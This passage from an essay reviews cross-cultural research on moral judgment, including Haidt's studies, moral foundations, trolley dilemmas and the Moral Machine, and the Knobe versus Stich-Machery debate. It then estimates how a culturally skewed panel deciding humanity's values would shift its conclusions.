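Haidt, Koller and Dias tested this in *Affect, Culture, and Morality* (1993) by interviewing 360 people in Philadelphia and the Brazilian cities of Recife and Porto Alegre. Half were adults and half were children, and each group was split evenly between richer and poorer backgrounds. The interviewers described acts that were offensive but, as far as possible, harmless, such as a woman cutting up an old flag and cleaning her toilet with it, or a family eating its dog after a car had killed it. They asked whether anyone was harmed, whether somebody should stop or punish the person, and whether the act would still be wrong in a country where it was normal.

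Students at elite universities mostly treated these acts as matters of custom or taste. Most of the others, especially in Brazil, considered them morally wrong. Among these people, how much a story bothered them predicted their judgments better than whether they thought the act had hurt anyone. In *The Righteous Mind* (2012), Haidt adds that class made a bigger difference than city. Well-educated people in the three cities resembled one another more than they resembled their poorer neighbours, so adding graduates from Porto Alegre to a panel of Americans would hardly change the panel's judgment of the dog story.

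Haidt wrote the stories to rule out harm, but he reports that people still said somebody had been harmed in 38% of cases. If beliefs about harm explained the disagreement, as Turiel objected, it should have shrunk when Haidt removed everyone who mentioned a victim, but it grew. This is the best evidence in these experiments that people differ in principle. It isn't conclusive, because someone who says that nobody in the story was harmed may still believe that such acts slowly corrupt a community, which is a belief about facts, even if it is very hard to test.

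#### Is class really that important?

The 1993 study compared groups that differed greatly. Among the adults, wealth went together with attending an elite university, so the study can't separate the effects of money from those of education. Later studies with much larger samples find much smaller differences.

It uses moral foundations theory, in which Haidt and others expanded Shweder's three ethics into five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. People usually fill in a questionnaire about how much each concern matters to them. Castilla-Estévez (2025), in *An explanation of social conflict?*, combined the available studies in three meta-analyses, one each for education, income and people's sense of their own social status. The analysis of education covered about 285,000 people. He expected people lower on the social ladder to care more about loyalty, authority and purity.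 The correlations were tiny:

| Moral concern | Education | Income | Sense of own status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.01 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Fairness | 0.02 | −0.07 | −0.05 |
| Loyalty | −0.08 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Authority | −0.09 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Purity | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Even the largest of these correlations, between education and concern for authority, explains less than 1% of the variation between people. If both measures follow a bell curve, the better-educated half of the population would average about 0.14 standard deviations below the other half in concern for authority. More educated people cared slightly less about loyalty and authority, while richer people cared slightly more. Selecting people for education would therefore shift these two concerns slightly in the opposite direction from selecting for wealth.

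Castilla-Estévez concludes that there is no moral divide between classes. His evidence supports this for the middle classes of rich societies, but not much beyond them. Most of the data came from the United States, and most participants were between lower-middle and upper-middle class. He acknowledges that the result might not hold for people with no education or for the very wealthy. The data include few people like those Haidt's team interviewed in the poorer parts of Recife, or like the founders and investors who might pay for the first scans. The methods also differ. Questionnaire respondents rate how relevant purity is in general, and a graduate might call it quite relevant while feeling no urge to stop a family from eating its dog.

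### Honour, manners and parents

The questionnaire may not work equally well across cultures. In *Culture and morality*, Wu, Ma-Kellams and colleagues (2025) note that the five concerns don't hold together the same way everywhere, and hold together less well outside WEIRD countries. If questions about loyalty measure one thing in Ohio and something else in Isfahan, comparing the average scores tells us little about which group is more loyal. Some researchers now divide fairness into equality and proportionality, because people who want everyone to get the same and people who want everyone to get what they deserve can both say they value fairness.

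Iran provides the clearest example of a concern that the original list left out. In *Foundations of Morality in Iran* (2020), Atari, Graham and Dehghani tested the questionnaire there and then built a new measure from Iranians' own moral vocabulary. They found a sixth concern, which Iranians call *qeirat*. It is close to honour and involves guarding and protecting female relatives, one's partner, the wider family and the country. They looked for it in a Western sample and didn't find it.

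Americans protect their families too, and many would call it love or loyalty. But for many Iranians these attitudes form a single virtue that a person can have or lack. Parts of it conflict with principles many Westerners hold, since a woman may not want her brother to guard her. If nobody on a panel had grown up with this idea, the members might discuss women's freedom at length without hearing the case their opponents would actually make.

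Language causes a related problem. Wu and colleagues describe research in which Westerners were more likely to call harmful acts immoral, while Chinese participants were more likely to apply the word to uncivilized acts, such as disrespecting one's parents or making loud noises. Some of this difference could be in vocabulary. People in both countries presumably consider murder far worse than being noisy, but the Chinese word that translators use for "immoral" may apply more naturally to bad manners than to murder.

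The ethic of community also affects whom people forgive. In *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked 301 Chinese and 273 American participants to judge 24 offences, such as hurting someone's feelings without apologising. They varied whether the offender was a parent, a superior at work, a colleague or a salesperson. The Chinese participants were stricter than the Americans towards superiors, colleagues and salespeople but more lenient towards parents, so neither group was consistently stricter.

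This could reflect a real difference in principle, because many Americans believe that an act is equally wrong whoever commits it, and a tradition that puts duty to parents near the centre of morality has reason to disagree. But the Americans averaged 44 years old and the Chinese participants 28. People in their forties may judge their parents differently from people in their twenties, particularly if they have become parents themselves. Ding and colleagues' comparison can't separate the effect of age from that of culture.

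### What nearly everyone approves of

Despite the differences found in these studies, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse concluded in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019) that societies share much of their morality. They started from the theory that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation, which predicts that people will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed things fairly and respecting other people's property. They then searched anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies for passages on whether people considered such behaviour good or bad.

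"Is It Good to Cooperate?" reports 962 judgments of seven cooperative behaviours, such as respecting others' property, and in 961 of them people considered the behaviour good. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where stealing openly from others could win admiration because it showed that a person wasn't afraid of them. Even there, people seem to have been admiring courage, which is also one of the seven behaviours.

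This is strong evidence against the idea that values vary without limit. If a panel concluded that bravery was bad or that nobody should ever return a favour, we could be fairly confident that it didn't speak for humanity. The count doesn't show that people in all 60 societies held all seven values, because the accounts often didn't mention some of them. It also depends on what anthropologists thought worth writing down. Approving of the same thing is also a low standard for agreement. A college student in Philadelphia and a village elder could both say that deferring to superiors is good, even if she means listening politely to her boss and he means marrying the person his father has chosen.

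Henrich and colleagues also list similarities between cultures, some of which help explain why moral argument across cultures is possible. Everywhere researchers have tested, people can recognise basic emotions in one another's faces. Children in China, the United States, Canada, Peru, India, Samoa and Thailand come to understand that another person can believe something false, at ages ranging from four to at least nine. Someone who gives little weight to intent when judging a theft can therefore still follow an argument about intent. Evidence from pairs of very different societies also suggests that people feel shame in similar ways and are good at noticing cheats. These similarities make it likelier that people could learn to understand each other's reasons, though they don't settle what people value.

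The agreement is weakest where two good things conflict. Helping relatives and dividing things fairly are both good, but they conflict when an official's cousin applies for a job. Curtin and colleagues cite research showing that people from societies with stronger kinship ties are more likely to favour family members for jobs and to say they would lie in court for a friend. They also give less blood anonymously. These people may still value honesty but rank it lower when someone close to them is in trouble, and a person who ranks it higher can't refute them by pointing to a fact. Dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several raise the same difficulty. Circumstances still have some influence on these rankings, because relying on relatives makes more sense where courts and employers can't be trusted. But a panel would probably find disagreements about ranking harder to resolve than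 disagreements about whether an act harms the dead.

Even where humanity agrees, a panel might not want to follow it. In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, researchers tested whether people in five small-scale societies and two large ones condemn a wrong less severely if it happened long ago or far away, or if a local authority has approved it. They found substantial support for this pattern. A panel that faithfully reported it would have to say that humanity cares less about distant wrongs, yet most of the people affected by decisions about the far future will live long after everyone alive today has died.

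## Trolley dilemmas and the dispute over shared moral intuitions

Nearly everyone thinks it is good to save lives and wrong to kill. Trolley dilemmas make these principles conflict, and researchers have put them to people in dozens of countries. People almost everywhere rank the sacrifices in the same order, from most to least acceptable, but the share who would accept any particular sacrifice varies a lot from country to country. Philosophers who study these results disagree about whether the agreement or the variation is the main finding. Someone choosing a panel needs to know about both, because they affect different decisions.

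### Three ways to save five people

In all three dilemmas, a runaway railway car is about to kill five people, and a bystander can save them by doing something that kills one other person. In the switch dilemma, he can divert the car onto a side track where one person is standing. In the footbridge dilemma, he can push a large man off a bridge into the car's path, and the man's body will slow the car before it reaches the five. The loop dilemma is like the switch dilemma, except that the side track curves back towards the five, so the car would still kill them if the one person weren't there to stop it.

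The dilemmas all involve the same number of deaths but differ in how the one person dies. In the switch dilemma, his death is a side effect, and the plan would work even better if the side track were empty. Pushing the man off the bridge works only because the car hits him, and it also requires the bystander to attack him physically. The loop dilemma helps separate these two features, because the car has to hit the one person but nobody has to touch him. Many people find it hard to say whether his death is intended or only foreseen.

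*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports answers from 70,000 visitors to a website that offered three dilemmas in ten languages. It includes only the 42 countries where at least 200 people answered all three. Averaged across countries, 81% of people chose to flip the switch, 72% chose to divert the car in the loop, and 51% chose to push the man, and the order was the same in every country.

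This order describes each country's totals, and many individuals may not share it. Someone who would sacrifice the one person in all three dilemmas, or in none, doesn't rank them. Given the average figures, as many as 70% of people could have answered the switch and the footbridge the same way, with the other 30% accounting for the whole difference.

The sample also had gaps. Of the 42 countries, 24 were European and none were African. The website was available in Arabic, but no Arab country supplied 200 people. A 2022 study by Bence Bago and colleagues covered 45 countries on every inhabited continent. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, people in all 45 were more willing to make the sacrifice in the switch dilemma than in the footbridge dilemma. Bago's team also found that physical force made a sacrifice less acceptable in Western, Eastern and Southern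 groups of countries. They found clear evidence that force matters more when the death is part of the plan only in the Western group.

### How much the level varies

In all 42 countries in the 2020 study, people ranked the three dilemmas in the same order and were least willing to push the man. Among countries with many participants, the difference in willingness between the switch and the loop was about the same everywhere. The difference between the loop and the footbridge varied even in the largest samples, where chance should have mattered least, so how much less willing people are to push the man seems to depend on where they live.

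Overall acceptance of the sacrifice also varied, and was generally lower in Eastern countries than in Western ones. Earlier studies exaggerated the difference because they mostly compared China or Japan with the United States. Awad and colleagues found that Americans were among the Westerners most willing to make the sacrifice, while Chinese and Japanese participants were among the least willing in the East. Acceptance also varied more among Asian countries than among Western ones. Judging by the order in which the paper lists them, Vietnam had the highest acceptance in Asia and China the lowest.

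Small farming communities don't fit a simple contrast between the West and everyone else either. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study in which indigenous people from a remote valley in Papua were less inclined than Canadians to sacrifice one person for several. But *Small-scale utilitarianism* (2021), by Jeffrey Winking and Jeremy Koster, reports high acceptance of such sacrifices among small-scale farmers in Nicaragua. Adding a single villager to a panel could therefore make the panel more or less accepting of these sacrifices, depending on the village.

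#### Fear of what others would think

Awad's team suspected that the differences were related to how easily people can replace their friends. In societies with what psychologists call low relational mobility, people keep the same friends and associates for life and have few chances to find new ones, so offending anyone is risky. Earlier experiments had found that people who endorse sacrifice in trolley dilemmas seem less trustworthy to others, so endorsing it might be riskier where a lost friend is hard to replace.

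The data fit this idea. Across 23 countries, relational mobility correlated with willingness to sacrifice one person in the switch (0.67), loop (0.56) and footbridge (0.64) dilemmas. These correlations remained after the researchers adjusted for wealth, religiosity and individualism. But most of the pattern came from Asian countries, and the published statistics imply that there were only six of them. The experiments on trust had also taken place only in Western countries, where mobility is high, so it is an assumption that the same loss of trust occurs in Japan.

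Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, looked more directly at the influence of other people's opinions. They asked 94 English and 94 Chinese participants how likely they would be to flip the switch or push the man, and how many people out of 100 would find the act morally acceptable. The two groups gave similar estimates of approval, but the Chinese participants said they were less likely to act, by about 0.28 standard deviations. Jiang and Harvey suggest that the Chinese participants cared more about the people who would disapprove.

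The evidence for this is fairly weak. The overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and the difference between the two kinds of question was barely significant. The follow-up tests seem to have treated each person's four answers as if they came from four people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The English participants were also older, with an average age of 40, compared with 27 for the Chinese participants.

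If the explanation is right, a secret ballot might bring the votes of members from different countries closer together. It would have less effect if a lifetime of caution had changed what people believe as well as what they admit to. Awad's team raise this possibility, suggesting that social pressure could make some ideas "unthinkable".

Some people may also have refused on principle. Jiang and Harvey mention an earlier study in which Chinese participants who left the switch alone most often said they had no right to intervene. Jiang and Harvey connect this answer with fear of blame, but someone could sincerely think that a bystander has no authority to decide who dies. Someone with that view might also doubt that fifty emulated people have the authority to settle humanity's future.

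### Forty million decisions

Most visitors knew Awad's website for the Moral Machine, a game about self-driving cars. A car's brakes have failed, and the player chooses whom it will kill, for example an old man crossing the road or a child in the car. The characters differ in age, sex, fitness, social status and whether they are crossing legally, and some are pets. In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Awad and another team, including Joseph Henrich, analysed about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

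Worldwide, players strongly preferred to save humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing a young character was 49 percentage points higher than that of sparing an old one. The researchers then grouped countries by the similarity of their answers, using only the 130 that had supplied at least 100 people, and found three clusters:

- A Western cluster contained North America and much of Europe.
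- An Eastern cluster contained countries such as China and Japan, and also Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- A Southern cluster contained most of Latin America, along with France and some places with French influence.

The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the others and strongest in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for saving humans over pets. Players in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of people who crossed illegally. Players in countries with high economic inequality made a bigger distinction between characters of high and low status.

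These differences are easy to overestimate. The chart comparing the clusters measures them in standard deviations between countries, which shows how unusual a cluster is but not how many decisions would change. If all countries were very similar, a country could be two standard deviations from the average and still make nearly the same choices as the others. On age, the clusters mostly disagreed about how strongly to favour the young, not whether to.

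A sample from nearly every country can still be unrepresentative. The players had internet access, had heard about the game and wanted to play it. The 2020 trolley study used the same website, and about 20,000 of its participants answered questions about themselves. Of these, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. They rated their religiosity at an average of 25 on a scale from 0 to 100, and they leaned left politically. Apart from their youth, they resemble the people most likely to get early places on a panel.

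Educated people in different countries tend to resemble one another, so the Moral Machine probably underestimates how much countries differ, and the agreement among the 42 countries in the trolley study may partly be agreement among similar young men. Bago's team recruited participants differently and still found the same ranking of switch and footbridge, so this problem is less worrying for the ranking than for the levels of approval.

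### Knobe's case that intuitions are shared

Philosophers who test a theory against their intuitions, the answers that seem right before any argument, may assume that other people share them. Experimental philosophers check this by asking people. Some of their early studies suggested that intuitions differ greatly between cultures, but other researchers could not reproduce several of those results.

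In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences* (2019), Knobe argued that researchers in the field had drawn the wrong conclusion from their own work. He cited 30 studies by 91 researchers, with 12,696 participants in all. He acknowledged that groups sometimes differ, but said that patterns first found in one group repeatedly appeared in others.

The argument is stronger because the patterns are odd. If people everywhere thought that parents owe more to their own children than to strangers, ordinary family life could explain it. An effect that Knobe himself discovered is harder to explain that way. It concerns someone who acts for his own reasons, knowing that the action will also affect other people and not caring whether it does. People tend to say he caused the effect intentionally if it is harmful but unintentionally if it is helpful, even though his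 attitude is the same in both cases.

Children show this pattern too. In one experiment, children hear about a boy called Andy who brings home a frog, knowing that it will upset his friend Janine or, in another version, make her happy. He doesn't care either way. Most three-year-olds can't follow this, and say that he does care even when the researcher has just told them he doesn't. By four, children can understand the story, and they already tend to say that harm is more intentional than help, though probably no one taught them this.

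In another example, from the philosophy of law, people in seven countries were more willing to agree that some actual laws are secret, or have similar faults, than that such laws could exist. This is inconsistent, because whatever is actual must be possible. It would be surprising if seven cultures had invented the same confusion separately. However, the countries were Brazil, Colombia, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and the United States, so the finding is only weak evidence about Asia or Africa.

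Knobe suggests that such intuitions may have an innate basis. If moral intuitions have one, psychologists could learn a good deal about how people everywhere think about morality by studying almost anyone.

### The charge of cherry-picking

In *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, Stich and Machery (2021) accused Knobe of choosing the studies that suited him. With a couple of afternoons' work and some suggestions from colleagues, they compiled a list of 100 studies that reported demographic differences. Knobe had cited only four of the papers containing these studies, and he had mentioned none of the ten studies that reported differences in the effect he had discovered.

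Stich and Machery also questioned how well Knobe's evidence had held up to testing. The failed replications that he counted in his favour all concerned studies from two papers, which critics had a reason to test because the papers attacked a common method in philosophy. Stich and Machery said that nobody had published an attempt to replicate any of the cross-cultural or developmental studies on Knobe's list. They seem to be wrong about the study with the children and the frog, since Knobe names three later papers that replicated or extended its finding. But their general point is fair, because researchers more often test results they dislike.

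Stich and Machery's total of over 40 million participants is much less impressive than it sounds. The Moral Machine accounts for about 99% of it, and the table counts that study's 40 million decisions as people, although each player could make many. Stich and Machery call the total rather misleading. Without the three largest studies, the total is a little over 93,000, which is still seven times Knobe's total.

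Many of the 100 studies also have little to do with culture, because Stich and Machery count personality, age, memory capacity and philosophical training as demographic features. Going by the labels in their table, 46 of the studies report differences associated with culture, and 18 of those concern moral judgments. Five of the 18 come from a single paper on a Mayan community and had about 30 participants each.

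In a small study, Linda Abarbanell and Marc Hauser found that rural Mayans did not judge a harmful act to be worse than an equally harmful failure to act, a distinction that Western participants usually make. If larger studies confirm this, the structure of moral judgment varies across populations, as does the rate at which people accept a sacrifice.

Neither list can show how common differences are. Knobe collected examples of recurring patterns, and Stich and Machery asked colleagues for examples of differences, so each list contains the kind of result its compilers were looking for. Counting studies also gives small and large differences equal weight. A proper comparison would measure the size of the difference in every study that tested more than one group. Stich and Machery note that many papers don't report the size of the difference, though Machery calculated it for some of them in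 a 2017 book.

### Different answers, similar patterns

In *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, Knobe accepted that the studies on their list had found real differences, but argued that many of them also showed surprising agreement.

His best example is the effect he discovered, which Erin Robbins and colleagues tested in several countries. In some places, people gave the opposite answers, calling help more intentional than harm. The story used in Samoa and Vanuatu was about a High Chief, and the researchers suspected that respect for chiefs had affected the answers. When they told the same story about a commoner, people there were much less likely to call the help intentional. The researchers concluded that people in these places probably share the usual idea of what makes an act intentional, but have different beliefs about chiefs.

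A team that included Stich and Machery asked people in 21 places whether anyone could have free will in a universe where earlier events fix everything that happens. The team found that answers to this question and to a second case differed less in Asia. Knobe (2021) analysed the first question separately in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*. Overall, 47% said free will was possible and 53% said it wasn't, and he found similar splits in every region.

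A panel drawn from any of these regions would start out roughly evenly divided on this question, and adding people from elsewhere wouldn't produce a clear majority. If many moral questions are like this, the long reflection would have trouble reaching a conclusion even with a perfectly representative panel.

The two sides disagree partly because they use different standards for whether an intuition varies. Knobe considers an intuition robust if a pattern found in one group also appears in another, even if the numbers differ. Stich and Machery count a significant difference in the numbers as variation, even if the pattern is the same. Both can therefore be right about the same data. In the 42-country trolley study, for example, the order of the three dilemmas by acceptance of the sacrifice was the same in every country, which supports Knobe, but the rates of acceptance differed between countries,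 which supports Stich and Machery.

Stich and Machery describe two studies of how people judge whether someone knows something, in which philosophers gave very different answers from both laypeople and other academics. The psychologists who ran the studies suggest that training in philosophy may work as an echo chamber. Knobe fully concedes that philosophers' intuitions can differ from everyone else's. Most of this evidence concerns knowledge, not morality, but it suggests that a panel chosen for philosophical competence could have different intuitions from ordinary people, even if ordinary people in every country agreed with one another.

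Knobe also suggests that culture may have little effect on many of the intuitions he discusses because people hardly ever talk about them. Parents don't explain to their children how to judge strange cases of accidental knowledge, for example. People do talk about morality and religion, so he thinks culture may affect those intuitions more. A panel on humanity's values would spend most of its time on moral and religious questions, so the many shared intuitions about knowledge and intention are weak evidence that its members' nationality wouldn't matter.

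### Using an order, or setting a threshold

A panel trying to understand the structure of moral thought could make good use of the shared order. It might ask why using a person as a tool seems worse than harming him as a side effect, and whether any principle explains this. Judging by the evidence from the 42 countries, members from anywhere would probably recognise the puzzle, and they could be fairly confident that it wasn't peculiar to Americans.

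Agreement would not make the intuition correct, however. Bago's team found that the use of physical force influenced people's judgments in every group of countries, and few philosophers think it matters in itself whether a killer uses his hands or a lever. If this influence is a bias, a representative panel would have it just as a panel of Californians would. Knobe points out that an innate origin could also count against an intuition, since the intuition might be a side effect of a mental process that exists for another purpose.

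Other decisions depend on the level of acceptance. Suppose the panel's job is to report humanity's values, and it has to say whether humanity permits sacrificing one person to save five. In 2012 Henrik Ahlenius and Torbjörn Tännsjö published a survey that used random samples of about 1,000 people each in the United States, China and Russia. Jiang and Harvey give these figures for the share who would make the sacrifice:

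| Dilemma | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 81% | 52% |
| Footbridge | 39% | 22% |

Respondents in both countries accept using the switch more often than pushing the man off the footbridge, so a panel from either country would rank the two cases the same way. If a panel permitted whatever a majority accepted, it would also reject the push in either country, despite the gap of 17 percentage points. Americans overwhelmingly accept using the switch, but the Chinese majority is so slim that it could be due to sampling error alone. Under a two-thirds rule, a natural precaution before allowing anyone to kill, an American panel would permit using the switch and a Chinese panel would not.

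So a difference in level changes the verdict only when the threshold lies between the two groups. An organiser who knew the threshold in advance could check whether the panel's composition was likely to matter. But the panel would probably have to choose its own threshold, and its members might disagree about that too.

Who answers within each country can matter as much as which countries take part. In the random sample, 39% of Americans would push the man. The average across the 42 countries in the online study was 51%, and the figure for its American participants was probably higher, since they were among the most willing to sacrifice one person to save others. The two surveys were years apart and may have worded the dilemma differently. But Awad and colleagues note that acceptance is higher among younger people and that the makeup of their sample may have raised it further. A panel recruited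 from the website's visitors might permit an act that the American public rejects.

Deliberation could also change how willing people are to flip the switch. Knobe cites research in which people who are better at questioning their first impressions are more likely to accept sacrifices for the greater good. Perhaps long reflection would make everyone more willing to flip the switch and bring Chinese and American members closer together. But these studies compared different people at one time and didn't follow anyone as they thought about the problem for longer. People who are better at questioning their first impressions may differ from others in many ways that extra thinking time wouldn't change.

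These surveys also don't show how many lives would have to be at stake before each person would flip the switch. They always set five lives against one, so someone who refuses might do it to save fifty people, or a million, or might never do it. Two countries that seem to differ widely at five lives could agree completely at fifty. Decisions about the far future could affect far more people, so a panel would have to ask its members about those larger numbers directly.

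## How far a skewed panel would shift its conclusions

The trolley surveys suggest that a panel's membership can decide a vote when support is above the threshold in one group and below it in another. How often that would happen depends on how skewed the panel is and how far apart the groups are. Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how large the shift would be.

### Two groups and one average

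Suppose humanity consists of two groups, Westerners and everyone else. The panel's average view mixes the two groups' averages in proportion to their seats, and humanity's average mixes them in proportion to population. Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$\text{shift} = (\text{panel share} - \text{population share}) \times \text{gap}$$

where both shares are the Westerners'. As an invented example, give a panel psychology's proportions, with 96% of the seats going to 12% of humanity, and suppose that Westerners score half a standard deviation higher on some question. (With a gap that size, a randomly chosen Westerner would outscore a randomly chosen person from elsewhere about 64% of the time.) The panel's average is then 0.84 × 0.5 = 0.42 standard deviations above humanity's. If Westerners hold only half the seats, the shift is 0.38 × 0.5 = 0.19.

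Fifty people picked at random from the whole world would typically miss humanity's average by about 0.14 standard deviations by chance. The larger shift is three times this chance error, and the smaller one is only slightly above it. A bigger panel would reduce the chance error but not the skew, so a thousand people in the same 96% proportion would still be off by 0.42 standard deviations.

Suppose the panel votes on a policy that 55% of Westerners and 40% of everyone else support. Humanity's support is 0.12 × 55 + 0.88 × 40 = 41.8%, but the panel's expected support is 0.96 × 55 + 0.04 × 40 = 54.4%, so a minority position among humanity becomes the expected majority position on the panel. With fifty members, the skewed panel would approve the policy about 69% of the time and a representative one about 9% of the time. If Westerners held half the seats, expected support would be 47.5%, and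 they would need more than two-thirds of the seats to bring it above 50%.

### Measured gaps in several groups

Treating everyone outside the West as one group is exactly what Henrich warned against. With several groups, each one's skew is multiplied by its own average, and the results are added up:

$$\text{shift} = \sum_i (s_i - p_i)\, m_i$$

Here $s_i$ is group $i$'s share of the panel, $p_i$ is its share of humanity, and $m_i$ is its average answer. Errors cancel when the groups with too many seats agree with those with too few.

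Real averages are available for some attitudes. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) uses a Gallup survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries that together hold about 90% of the world's population. Each country's sample was nationally representative and typically included 1,000 people. To measure patience, interviewers asked people to choose five times between money today and a larger sum in a year, and to rate their own willingness to wait. To measure altruism, they asked how much of an unexpected €1,000, or a local equivalent, people would donate, and how willing they were to give to good causes. The survey also measured risk taking, trust, returning favours and punishing unfairness.

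The survey's regional averages can replace the assumed gap. Imagine a panel with 75% of its seats held by people from the United States, Canada and Australia, 21% by Western Europeans and 4% by people from South and East Asia. For humanity, take rough population shares of 54% for South and East Asia, 16% for sub-Saharan Africa, 8% for South America, 7% for North Africa and the Middle East, and 5% each for Western Europe, Eastern Europe and the three English-speaking countries. The formula then gives these shifts, in standard deviations:

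| Attitude | Panel's shift | Share of variation between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Patience | +0.65 | 13.5% |
| Trust | +0.21 | 8.2% |
| Returning favours | +0.14 | 12.0% |
| Altruism | +0.14 | 12.3% |
| Risk taking | +0.08 | 9.0% |
| Punishing unfairness | −0.01 | 7.0% |

The same panel would be badly wrong about patience and almost exactly right about punishing unfairness. This is partly because countries vary more in patience, but also because Westerners are at one end of the range. All ten of the most patient countries are in Western Europe or are English-speaking countries that Europeans settled. Countries vary nearly as much in returning favours, but the lowest scores on that trait are in sub-Saharan Africa and most of Asia is close to Western Europe, so a panel full of Westerners ends up near the middle.

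Patience seems like the attitude that matters most to a panel on the far future, but measured patience may depend partly on people's circumstances. Someone who takes the money today may have a sick child or doubt that the later payment will ever arrive. Falk and colleagues scaled the sums to each country's median household income, which makes the stakes comparable but doesn't make poor people's needs less urgent. An emulated person with no bills to pay might become more patient quite quickly. The regional averages can also hide large differences between, say, India and Japan.

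### Why most disagreement is local, and why skew still matters

The right-hand column of the table shows that only 7% to 13.5% of the variation in these attitudes lies between countries. The rest is between people in the same country. Falk and colleagues conclude that individual characteristics explain people's preferences better than national borders do.

The more people within each country vary, the less a given difference between country averages affects a vote. Suppose two countries' averages differ by one point on a ten-point scale. If the standard deviation within each country is two points, the gap is 0.5 standard deviations, and a policy with 50% support in one country could have 69% in the other. If the standard deviation is four points, the gap is 0.25 standard deviations, and support in the second country is only 60%. The averages are the same in both cases, but the wider spread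 puts more of the second country's people in the minority.

Nationality can still matter even though countries account for only a tenth of the variation. In the invented example, the gap of 0.5 between Westerners and others accounts for under 3% of the variation across humanity (0.12 × 0.88 × 0.5² ≈ 0.026), yet it moved the panel by 0.42. Variation between groups depends on the square of the gap, so a moderate gap accounts for only a small share of the total. The shares in the table imply that two randomly chosen countries would typically differ by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because careless answers add to the variation within a country but mostly average out in its mean.

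The survey's count of significant differences can make countries seem further apart than they are. Between 78% and 83% of all pairs of countries differed significantly on each attitude, but with a thousand people in each country, a gap of about 0.12 is enough for statistical significance. Gaps that small would rarely change a panel's conclusions.

If most variation is within countries, choosing unusual people from every country can distort a panel as much as choosing too many Americans. Falk and colleagues found that people who considered themselves good at maths were more patient, more willing to take risks and more altruistic, and that women were less patient and less willing to take risks than men but more altruistic. Such relationships are usually weak, but panel members might be chosen from the extremes of a trait. If a trait and an attitude both follow bell curves, the top 1% on the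 trait will differ from the average on the attitude by about 2.7 standard deviations multiplied by the correlation between them. The correlation of −0.09 between education and concern for authority was negligible among ordinary Americans, but a panel drawn from the most educated 1% would score about a quarter of a standard deviation below average on concern for authority. This assumes that the relationship holds at the extremes, which it may not.

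#### Values that differ more between countries

Patience and trust aren't moral values in the usual sense. Fischer and Schwartz (2011) examined values directly in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, using three sets of data: students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples from 19 European countries, and representative samples from 62 countries in the World Values Survey. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere rated values associated with autonomy, relatedness to others and competence as highly important. Students and teachers in different countries might resemble one another more than their compatriots do, so it is reassuring that the representative samples showed the same pattern.

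Only conformity values showed signs of belonging to a culture in the strong sense, which requires that people within a country mostly agree about a value while countries differ on it. This is awkward for a panel because members' views on how far to restrain themselves to avoid upsetting others affect what they are willing to say in a discussion, as well as what they conclude.

Large gaps probably remain on sexual morality too. In Pew Research Center surveys from 2019, 72% of Americans said that society should accept homosexuality, compared with 37% of Indians and 7% of Nigerians. If Americans represented the West and Indians represented everyone else, support would be about 41% in humanity and 71% on the 96% Western panel, enough to pass even a two-thirds rule. Using one country to represent each group is crude, but no plausible choice of countries would make this gap small.

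Happiness is a less obvious example. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* used two datasets, in which 7,167 people in 41 countries and 12,819 people in 49 countries said how an ideal person would answer questions about life satisfaction. The ideal level of satisfaction varied systematically with the cultural factors behind the WEIRD label. Moral philosophers often treat more happiness as obviously better, other things being equal. A panel whose members all shared that assumption might spend centuries working out how to maximize happiness without asking whether most people want it maximized.

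#### What a cultural distance measures

An organiser could look for such gaps with the cultural-distance tool that Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues published in 2020. According to *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, they calculated distances between countries from the 2005 and 2010 waves of the World Values Survey. *The “WEIRDEST” Organizations in the World?* describes a scale from 0 to a theoretical maximum of 1, with the United States at 0 when it is the reference point.

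The method comes from genetics, where a similar number measures the share of a gene's variation that lies between two populations rather than within them. The method treats a survey question as a gene and the possible answers as its variants. Two populations with the same mix of answers would be at distance 0, and two that were each unanimous, but on different answers, would be at distance 1.

Small numbers on this scale can mislead for the same reason that small shares of variance can. For a single yes-or-no question, 55% support in one population and 40% in another gives a distance of only about 0.02, yet that gap is enough to flip the majority. The American and Nigerian answers on homosexuality give about 0.44, and an overall distance can hide a disagreement that sharp. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science mentions that researchers may be able to use the tool along separate dimensions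 of culture, which would suit a panel better. The panel's organisers could choose members for their distance on religion or family duty and ignore questions irrelevant to its work.

### Views that nobody on the panel holds

An average can be nearly right while an important minority view is missing altogether. Suppose 2% of Westerners and 11% of everyone else believe that nobody should copy a human mind. On a panel that is 96% Western, each seat has a 0.96 × 2 + 0.04 × 11 = 2.36% chance of going to someone who believes this. The chance that none of twenty members does is

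$$(1 - 0.0236)^{20} \approx 0.62$$

On a representative panel of twenty, such people would hold 9.92% of the seats on average, and the chance of including none of them falls to 12%. The skewed panel would need 88 members to bring the chance that low. A panel with Westerners in half the seats would fall in between, with a 26% chance of including no one who holds the view.

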